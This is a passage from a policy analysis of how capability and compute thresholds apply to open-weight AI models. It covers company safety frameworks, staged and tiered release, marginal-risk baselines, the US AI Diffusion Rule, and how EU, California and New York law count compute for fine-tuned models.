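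A high rating still has different consequences for open and closed models. Meta's rule allows the release of a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's example for biology is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% under typical attacks. A closed service might meet that standard. For an open-weight model, Meta says it will also consider attackers who can retrain the model, and trained refusals have not withstood retraining. Under this rule, Meta could release the weights of a high-risk model only if it found a much more durable safeguard.

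Meta's 2025 framework listed "Do not release" as the measure for high-risk models, and the 2026 version replaced this with "Deploy with mitigations". For open weights, the change should make little difference until such a safeguard exists, unless Meta accepts weaker evidence. The new version also made it easier for a model to be rated high-risk, because the model now has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than uniquely enable one.

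Meta is less demanding about later changes. It presumes that minor fine-tuning or added tools leave a model in the same risk category, even if they increase its dangerous abilities. But it promises to update its safety report when a model moves from a closed service to open release. That matters for Muse Spark because Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* on the original closed model covered the security of its weights as well as its abilities, and publishing the weights makes that security irrelevant.

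In August, two months before the release, Meta committed to publishing Muse Spark 1.2 when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). Such a public promise makes it harder to act on a bad test result. Mint reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people can modify it, and that the model met criteria from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April document has a different name, so Meta may have applied newer rules. Under the April rules, a model rated moderate risk before safeguards would not have needed the extra training, and for a high-risk model the training would probably have been too easy to remove.

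When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it also applied its ordinary threshold to a modified version of the model. Under its Preparedness Framework, publishing a model's weights can be a reason for a new assessment. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of the safeguards that would normally go into the second report no longer apply once a model's weights are released. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's November account of risk management focuses on models that it runs and can monitor.

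*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie stricter security and deployment controls to capability thresholds. If a threshold requires a company to protect a model's weights from theft, the company also has a reason not to publish them, though it can still offer the model as a closed service with safeguards. In practice, one threshold can therefore restrict open release more than closed service, without a separate threshold for open models.

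Such a limit binds only the company that adopts it. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. Those tests differ from the ones Anthropic used for weapons, so the comparison doesn't establish that R1 was dangerous. It does show that two developers can make very different decisions about models of similar general ability.

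### GLM-5.3 and staged release

A developer with a model near the limit has more options than publishing it or keeping it closed. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable for the published model and for likely modified versions | Full open release, with documentation and monitoring of reported effects |
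| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates open release |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | No release until the developer has evaluated it again |

The condition for the green zone already covers maliciously fine-tuned versions of a model, so a developer that places a model there should not need to lower the threshold further to account for modification. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only measures available under the framework are those taken by parties other than the developer.

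Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Because the model had both defensive and offensive uses, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model as a service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues don't report the partners' results or a score that would have stopped the release, and Z.ai helped write the framework that praises the process.

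Staging a release can give defenders a head start and reveal a danger while the developer can still withhold the weights. It doesn't make the final weights safer unless the developer changes them in response. Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks after announcing the model, so any head start was short, and it ended before Mozilla published the Firefox fixes that Epoch AI's researchers turned into attacks.

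In the framework's terms, Z.ai first treated GLM-5.3 as a yellow-zone model and then released it as a green-zone one. That sequence is reasonable if the evaluation showed that modified versions would pose an acceptable risk. If the risk stayed the same while Z.ai waited, the delay only postponed a yellow-zone problem. Outsiders would need the evaluation results to tell which happened.

### Tiers of access, and who assigns them

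Other proposals would make restricted access permanent for some models. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open but limit the most advanced ones to verified researchers if those models exceed a safety threshold and have clear scientific value. They point to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which require users to meet security standards. They also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

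When approved users can download a model's weights, a single leak has the same effect as publishing them. If 1,000 users download the model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the model in a sandbox avoids this risk, but it also prevents some of the local and private uses that make open weights valuable.

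In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that developers alone now decide whether to publish a model's weights, without shared standards. They would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, but they don't propose numerical triggers. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

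Toh and Jain set out the triggers in more detail. Their Tier 1 is for learning and allows open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with open or restricted weights depending on the model. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use and nobody may download publicly. A model gets the highest tier indicated by any of four measures:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety)

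The capability measure uses training computation as a rough floor and gives most weight to tests of dangerous abilities. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. Taking the highest measure, rather than adding the measures together, avoids counting the same danger more than once. An educational assistant with modest abilities could therefore be placed in Tier 3 if it can work for long periods with authority to act for its user.

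Another part of the proposal brings back the double-counting problem. If testers show that someone can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the developer provides better evidence. People can remove trained refusals from almost every open-weight model, so this rule could move many Tier 2 models into Tier 3 and end their public release. If the capability tests already used versions without refusals, the same weakness is counted twice. The rule makes more sense for a model whose capability score depended on its refusals.

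Toh and Jain also give a general formula for access:

permitted access = the widest access at which expected risk ≤ the regulator's risk tolerance

Expected risk depends on a model's capability, autonomy and field of use, and on how much control remains at its level of access. Control weakens as access widens, so with the same tolerance for harm, a regulator can allow less capability in a model released for public download than in one offered as a monitored service. This is a good reason for different capability limits, provided that the regulator measures capability in the same way for both. Toh and Jain don't give numbers for the risk or the tolerance.

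Developers could assign the tiers, governments could set them in law, or an independent body could certify them. Toh and Jain think developers would be fast but lack outside checks, and legislation would be authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international organisation to set common criteria. They would pattern that organisation on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that let computers on the internet communicate. Companies have a strong reason to follow those standards, because otherwise their products may not work with anyone else's. But a developer that ignored an access tier would still have a working model, and might gain users by being the only one to publish its weights.

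## Should models that are already public raise the threshold for later ones?

Once a dangerous model is public, a regulator gains less by blocking another model that can do the same things. In the earlier example, the best public model scored 72 after fine-tuning. A new model that scored 71 would be over the threshold of 70, but anyone could already download a model that helps at least as much. Under the baseline treatment, the regulator would therefore allow the new model. But if the regulator did this every time, the least cautious developer in the world would set the limit for everyone.

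### What marginal risk measures

Under the baseline treatment, a regulator counts only marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it doesn't

A policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), recommended comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) then gave this idea its standard form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Less than a year later, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus on judging openness this way.

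The method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the attackers' resources, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, an open model can write phishing emails, but so can people, and filters catch many of these emails whoever wrote them. By contrast, fine-tuning an image model to make sexual pictures of a specific person was a new risk.

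Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and often found the evidence for added risk lacking. They also cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Models have improved greatly since then, so those results are poor evidence about current models, though the six steps still apply.

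*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also warns against including the risk expected from competitors in the baseline, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### When a weaker model still adds risk

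Restricting a model achieves little if attackers would use a stronger one that is already public. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine the assumption that attackers would switch models, in the case of companies that relax their safeguards because a rival's are weaker. The assumption requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

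Hardware requirements can make it hard to switch to a model that is already public. Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, while the smaller gpt-oss model fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. A new model could be far weaker than Kimi K3 and still add risk if it were the best one that ran on a laptop.

Price matters too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that one long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices and exclude labour and other expenses. The models may not have performed equally well, but an attacker who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus may not need Opus, even if it performs better.

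A regulator should therefore compare a new model with the best one a given attacker could find, run and afford. That comparison covers only deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad medical advice, or from a model encouraging suicide, probably grows with the number of people exposed. A second model with the same fault can double the harm if it reaches as many new users as the first.

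### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government briefly put the baseline treatment into an export regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new controlled item, 4E091, covering the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including both pre-training and later training.

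A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. The bureau would normally refuse applications for most countries, but firms based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could qualify for an exception if they met security conditions. Customers abroad could still use the models through a hosted service.

The rule exempted all open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model would have no reason to steal it.

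A note to the control turned that second exemption into a compute test:

licence threshold = 10²⁶ or N, whichever is higher

N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, using the most efficient published methods. Suppose someone released the weights of a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match. A company could then export a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence, although it would have needed one before that release. The note also prevented N from falling as training methods improved, so the threshold could only rise.

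This test did not quite match its purpose. The bureau observed that developers of closed models had private methods that produced more capable models with the same computation. A closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore be exempt even if it was more capable than the best open model. The rule also compared models by their combined scores on widely used benchmarks, which could miss a closed model that was unusually skilled in biology but ordinary overall.

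Under another note, a company that trained a published model further and kept the result private needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher. The bureau's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the bureau probably intended 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶. With N at 4 × 10²⁶, the company could, without a licence, add 10²⁶ operations, the amount that would normally bring a new model under the control.

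Any developer in the world could thus have loosened the rule for every closed model by publishing a better open one, and an American company could have freed its own closed models this way. The bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks of open-weight models, but the rule set no level at which the bureau would start to restrict them. This was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

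The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI uses a similar comparison more narrowly. It exempts a model from the commitment on security against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This use is easier to defend because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

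### Company rules tied to what rivals release

AI companies have made similar allowances for themselves. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

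Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency.

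Anthropic has since replaced the 2025 wording. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the rewritten policy moved away from a commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

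Under both the OpenAI clause and Anthropic's 2025 clause, a rival's release changes only the safeguards needed for a model above the level of ability that counts as dangerous. The level itself stays the same. But for a company deciding whether to release a model, the effect can be much the same as a higher threshold.

These clauses also apply to closed rivals, but an open-weight model is a better baseline in some ways. Other companies can test it directly, whereas they have to guess at some of the safeguards around a closed service. It is also permanent. If a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival's hosted model has none, it loses that justification if the rival adds some the next week. However, OpenAI's promise to remain more protective means little when the baseline is an open-weight model. Anyone can strip a published model's refusals, so almost any working filter on a closed service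 would keep that promise.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks referred to competitors' models in some way. Google DeepMind, for instance, may reduce the security of a model's weights if public models with similar abilities have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score for allowing competitors' risk to justify its deployment decisions. No company in that evaluation scored 25% or more for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

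### How small steps add up

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. After each release, the existing risk includes the model just published, so the increases compound:

total increase after n releases = (1 + 0.05)ⁿ − 1

Ten releases raise the risk by about 63%, although each developer can truthfully report adding only 5%. The permitted increase also grows with each release. If the risk starts at 100, the first release may add 5 and the tenth nearly 8.

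*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth of this kind and rejects judging each open-weight release against the previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, so the total could rise undetected. Williams and colleagues describe a faster route, in which one company abandons a safeguard and several competitors follow at once.

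Marginal risk can look small even when the total risk is enormous. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If any one of them stopped, it would still be 75%. Each can therefore say that it adds only 12.5 percentage points, and that figure shrinks as the other two become more reckless. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects to the concept for this reason, arguing that it has come to be used to justify unacceptable risks.

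Courts in some jurisdictions would reject a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but these courts would hold all five liable.

The objection applies to rules that permit a small increase each time. It has less force against a rule that exempts only models weaker than the best public one, since those don't raise the highest level of ability already available, though they can still add users or lower costs. Under the Diffusion Rule, risk would have accumulated through the exemption for open-weight models. Each open model that set a new record could have added any amount of risk, and it would also have raised the threshold for closed models.

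### Fixed baselines, budgets and reviews

One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and recommends that developers state which they use. Another reply is a cumulative budget: a regulator decides how much added risk is acceptable in total, then subtracts the risk each release adds. A regulator could also update the baseline only at set intervals.

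The table applies these rules to the same ten releases, spread evenly over two years. Each release would add 5% to the risk at the time.

| Rule | Releases allowed | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% above the latest public models | 10 | 63% |
| At most 5% above a fixed baseline | 1 | 5% |
| Cumulative budget of 25% | 4 | 22% |
| At most 5% above a baseline updated once a year | 2 | 10% |

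A fixed baseline and a budget can lead to different decisions when the number of models matters. Ten equally capable models might each pass when compared with a fixed baseline, but together reach enough people to use up a budget.

A regulator who measures every model against a fixed 2023 baseline will keep blocking models that score 71 even if one scoring 72 is already public, which does little for safety and deprives people of the models' benefits. It makes more sense to use current public models as the baseline when judging what blocking one more release would achieve, and 2023 as the baseline when judging how much danger has built up and how much society should spend on defences.

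A budget is harder to run than the table suggests. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as expected harm over a given period, calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by its harm and adding up the results. It then limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute. To extend this to releases by competing companies in different countries, somebody would have to divide up the budget. If developers could claim it in order of release, they would have a reason to publish early. A regulator also couldn't recover any of the budget by recalling a model, though better defences might reduce the harm existing models could do.

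Periodic review is the most practical of these replies, provided that it doesn't just accept whatever developers have published in the meantime. Tse and colleagues agree that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already accessible at low cost. But they note that few evaluations measure added risk systematically, and that a comparison at release can't show how much harm will follow. They want defined triggers for repeating the comparison. Commey suggests several, including new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs and evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards.

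### How long a closed-model threshold protects anyone

If open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, a limit that applies only to closed models can delay public access to an ability but not prevent it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. In July, the AI Security Institute had estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in tests during 2025.

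The gap in general ability may be shorter. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares models using benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. By that measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. A rule that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would therefore have done little to keep those abilities from the public.

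On these estimates, a threshold that keeps a dangerous closed model off the market delays public access to its capabilities by roughly three to seven months, after which the public can download a similar model. That may be enough time to fix many software flaws if defenders get access to the closed model at the start, but not to develop a vaccine. The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for a given model might have lapsed after a similar interval, once open developers caught up.

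The lag isn't fixed, however. Developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of closed ones, so keeping a closed model off the market may also slow its open competitors. Raschka's figure compares released models, and companies develop closed models for some time before releasing them, so defenders who get early access could have a head start of more than three months.

The lag between closed and open releases also doesn't show when a particular attacker will be able to use the ability. An attacker without 64 AI chips may wait much longer than that, while one who steals the closed model's weights won't wait at all.

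### Whom withholding delays

Commey builds a mathematical model around those differences, with three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easily available, and the many separate people and organisations that defend computer systems. If access to a model is restricted, the first group may find a substitute by stealing a model, copying one through its outputs or using a foreign release. Defenders often have fewer ways to get a substitute.

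Each group i finds a substitute at a rate λᵢ per year, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ. Releasing the model gives access immediately to everyone in the group who would still have been waiting:

ability gained by group i at time t = qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

Here qᵢ is how useful the model is to that group, and the exponential term is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute after t years. If the model is equally useful to every group, Commey's illustrative rates give the following effect after one year.

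| Group | Average wait under restriction | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 13 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No realistic substitute | About 0% | About 100 points |

Restricting a model delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries when the adversaries find substitutes faster. That alone doesn't favour release, because restriction delays opportunistic attackers most of all. If the model were five times as useful to sophisticated adversaries as to defenders, releasing it could also help those adversaries more, despite their faster access to substitutes.

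Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Commey's model adds up each policy's benefits, then subtracts its harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Harm rises faster as attackers get further ahead of defenders. Sophisticated adversaries can remove a published model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunistic attackers.

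Early access is useful only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In this formula, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ_S is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. In Commey's main case μ is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. Three months of early access then succeeds about 42% of the time, and six months about 60%. Even unlimited early access would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries are sometimes faster. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, a full year of early access would succeed only 11% of the time.

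With the main set of values, early access followed by release did best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values, and immediate release with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

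As Commey stresses, these percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right. The values are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on their ranges. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. In the model, each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time and doesn't depend on what the other groups do. A substitute is also either adequate or useless, though a real one might help with only part of an attack.

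Commey discounts the future at a rate of 0.35 a year in every combination, so continuing harm five years after release gets about 17% of the weight of the same harm at release. The separate penalty for irreversible losses partly offsets this, but its size is also assumed. A regulator worried about permanent copies of a model that could help make biological weapons would probably choose a much lower discount rate, which could change the ranking.

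The model is still useful for deciding how an existing public AI model should affect the threshold for later ones. If a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding another model can't take that ability away, and may deny defenders a tool. But if the substitute is an open-weight model, defenders can download it too. If both groups would find one within two months on average, then after a year a new release would add less than one percentage point to either group's access. The new model would then add little risk, but also little benefit unless it was cheaper, easier to run or better at something defenders needed.

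## How do compute thresholds count a model built on someone else's weights?

Regulators would not need to compare models' abilities if training computation were a good enough substitute. The European Union, California and New York use training computation to decide which models their AI laws cover. A company that does all of a model's training can add up the operations and compare the total with the threshold. With an open-weight model, someone else may continue the training, so lawmakers have to decide whether the modifier's count starts at zero or at the original developer's total.

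### Two ways to add up

Cumulative counting includes all the computation in a model's history, whoever paid for it. Incremental counting includes only what the modifier added. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a modifier trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴:

cumulative count = 9 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵

incremental count = 2 × 10²⁴

With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the modified model exceeds the limit by the cumulative count but reaches a fifth of it by the incremental count. The extra training is 22% of the original. If an H100 chip runs at about half of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the extra training takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $4.5 million at $4 per chip-hour, which is far beyond a hobbyist's means.

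The case for cumulative counting is that a modified model usually keeps most of what the base model learned. But cumulative counting alone would make a student who fine-tunes a very large model for an afternoon responsible for the whole model. Incremental counting keeps people's duties in proportion to their work, but it treats a powerful model as a small one if the last person to train it did little. Lawmakers have mostly combined the two, using the cumulative count to classify the model and the incremental count to decide whether the modifier is responsible for it. Under this approach, a model can be over the limit without either the developer or the modifier being responsible for it.

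### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities depends on cumulative computation of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes the "provider", the party with legal duties for a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. A modifier becomes the provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission uses this as an indication:

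modifier's computation > ⅓ × original model's computation

In the example, a third of the base model's training compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The modifier added only 2 × 10²⁴, so it does not become a provider, and the original developer's own model remains below 10²⁵. Nobody has to notify the Commission about the modified model, even though its training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The same model would have required notification if the original developer had done the extra training, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of one model's life.

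If the modifier had added 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, it would have become the provider. The Commission also counts the computation used to train any weights a model starts from, so the total would be 1.21 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the most natural reading, this modifier would go from having no duties to having the duties that apply to the most advanced models.

The limit is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10²³ for one with 400 billion, if all parameters are active. A draft from April 2025 used a fixed limit of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Someone fine-tuning Qwen3-8B would have reached that limit after about 63 billion tokens. Reaching the final limit would take 12 trillion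 tokens, which is nearly 200 times as many and a third of the 36 trillion used to train the original model.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls primarily forward-looking. One of its reasons for the one-third figure is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This division of work makes sense when the base model is above 10²⁵, because its developer already has to assess systemic risk. But the developer of the 9 × 10²⁴ model has no such duty, so the law doesn't require anyone to consider what a 22% addition might do.

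This gap affects closed models less. When the Commission decides whether the original provider or a customer modified a model, it may consider who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the modification could therefore count as the provider's, and the compute used would be added to the provider's cumulative total.

### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

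A modifier can apply a relative limit only if they know how much computation went into training the original model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the developer may not have disclosed the number of training tokens. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original computation, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ (3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't. The Commission uses 10²³ as its rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

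If the base model's training compute is public, a modifier can see that adding 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well under one third of it. If the developer hasn't disclosed the total and the modifier can't otherwise find or estimate it, the same addition is 60 times the lower fallback figure, and the modifier becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. That fallback figure corresponds to about $75,000 of computation, which many start-ups could afford.

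Estimation errors also cause problems near the one-third threshold. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%, but a modifier who uses 30% of the base model's training compute would appear to exceed the threshold after underestimating the base model's compute by just over 10%.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. New York adopted a similar definition when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

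A law can count a model's compute cumulatively without making the modifier responsible for the model. The New York amendment, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶-operation definition. If both figures in the example were ten times larger, the base model would be at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the modified one at 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would make it a frontier model. But the modifier would have used only 2 × 10²⁵, and the original developer would have stayed below the threshold, so neither would be a frontier developer.

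A court could read the text differently, because the definition of computing power mentions "the original training run" but doesn't specify who must have carried it out. But the condition about what the person "has used" would have little effect if a modifier could meet it with someone else's computation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's definition of a frontier model as tracking California's, so the results should be similar in both states.

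The duties are mainly about disclosure. In New York, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that added more than 10²⁶ operations of its own to an existing model would spend about $225 million under the assumptions above, so it would probably already be a large company.

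### The separate threshold in SB 1047

California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, with a specific threshold for fine-tuning, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

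The original developer remained responsible for copies with less fine-tuning than that, which the bill called "derivatives", while anyone who made larger modifications was responsible for the result. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling critical harm.

The table compares the rules for a base model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is over every limit. The costs use the same chip speed and price as before.

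| Rule | Addition that makes the modifier responsible | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 4 × 10²⁵ | $90 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | $225 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ | $67 million |

SB 1047 would have held modifiers responsible at the smallest amount of added compute, but only if the base model was itself covered. Someone who added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a base model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ would have fallen outside the fine-tuning clause, because the base model used too little compute to be covered and the added compute was also below the clause's minimum.

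Earlier drafts of SB 1047 came closer to solving two of these problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes a version that set the limit at a quarter of the computation used to train the original model. Developers who let others fine-tune their models would have had to give them enough information to work out whether they had reached that limit, so fallback figures like the EU's would have been unnecessary. Another draft would have counted a model's worst-case capability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it defined hazardous capabilities to include those that would appear only after fine-tuning or other post-training.

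### Four modifiers in a row

People often modify models that others have already modified. Suppose four unrelated companies, A to D, each take the latest version of the 9 × 10²⁴ base model and add 30% to the running total:

total after n modifiers = 9 × 10²⁴ × 1.3ⁿ

| Company | Adds | Running total | Share of the model it received | Share of the first base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 30% |
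| B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.52 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 39% |
| C | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.98 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 51% |
| D | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.57 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 66% |

The total compute used to build D's model is more than two and a half times the EU's limit. Whether anyone is responsible for it depends on what the Commission means by the "original model", and its guidelines do not discuss models that several companies modify in turn. If it means the model that each company received, no company exceeds the one-third threshold. If it means the first base model, B becomes a provider at 39%, and so do C and D.

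B's position could also depend on whether A discloses how much computation it used. If A doesn't and B can't estimate the amount, one of the fallback figures applies. B's addition of 3.5 × 10²⁴ exceeds both, though only narrowly if A's model counts as having systemic risk.

The original chain is too small for the American laws to apply. If every figure were ten times larger, D's model would have taken 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but the base model's developer would have used only 9 × 10²⁵ and no modifier more than 5.9 × 10²⁵. On the reading above, D's model would then be a frontier model in California and New York, but none of the four companies would be a frontier developer. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group of people acting in concert, so one company could not avoid the law just by dividing the work among partners, but the law would still not cover four unconnected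 companies.

A added 2.7 × 10²⁵ of compute, which is below SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning, so the bill would have covered A's model only if a court had added that compute to the base model's total and the cost condition was met. In that case, B's 3.5 × 10²⁵ would have been enough for B's model to be covered too.

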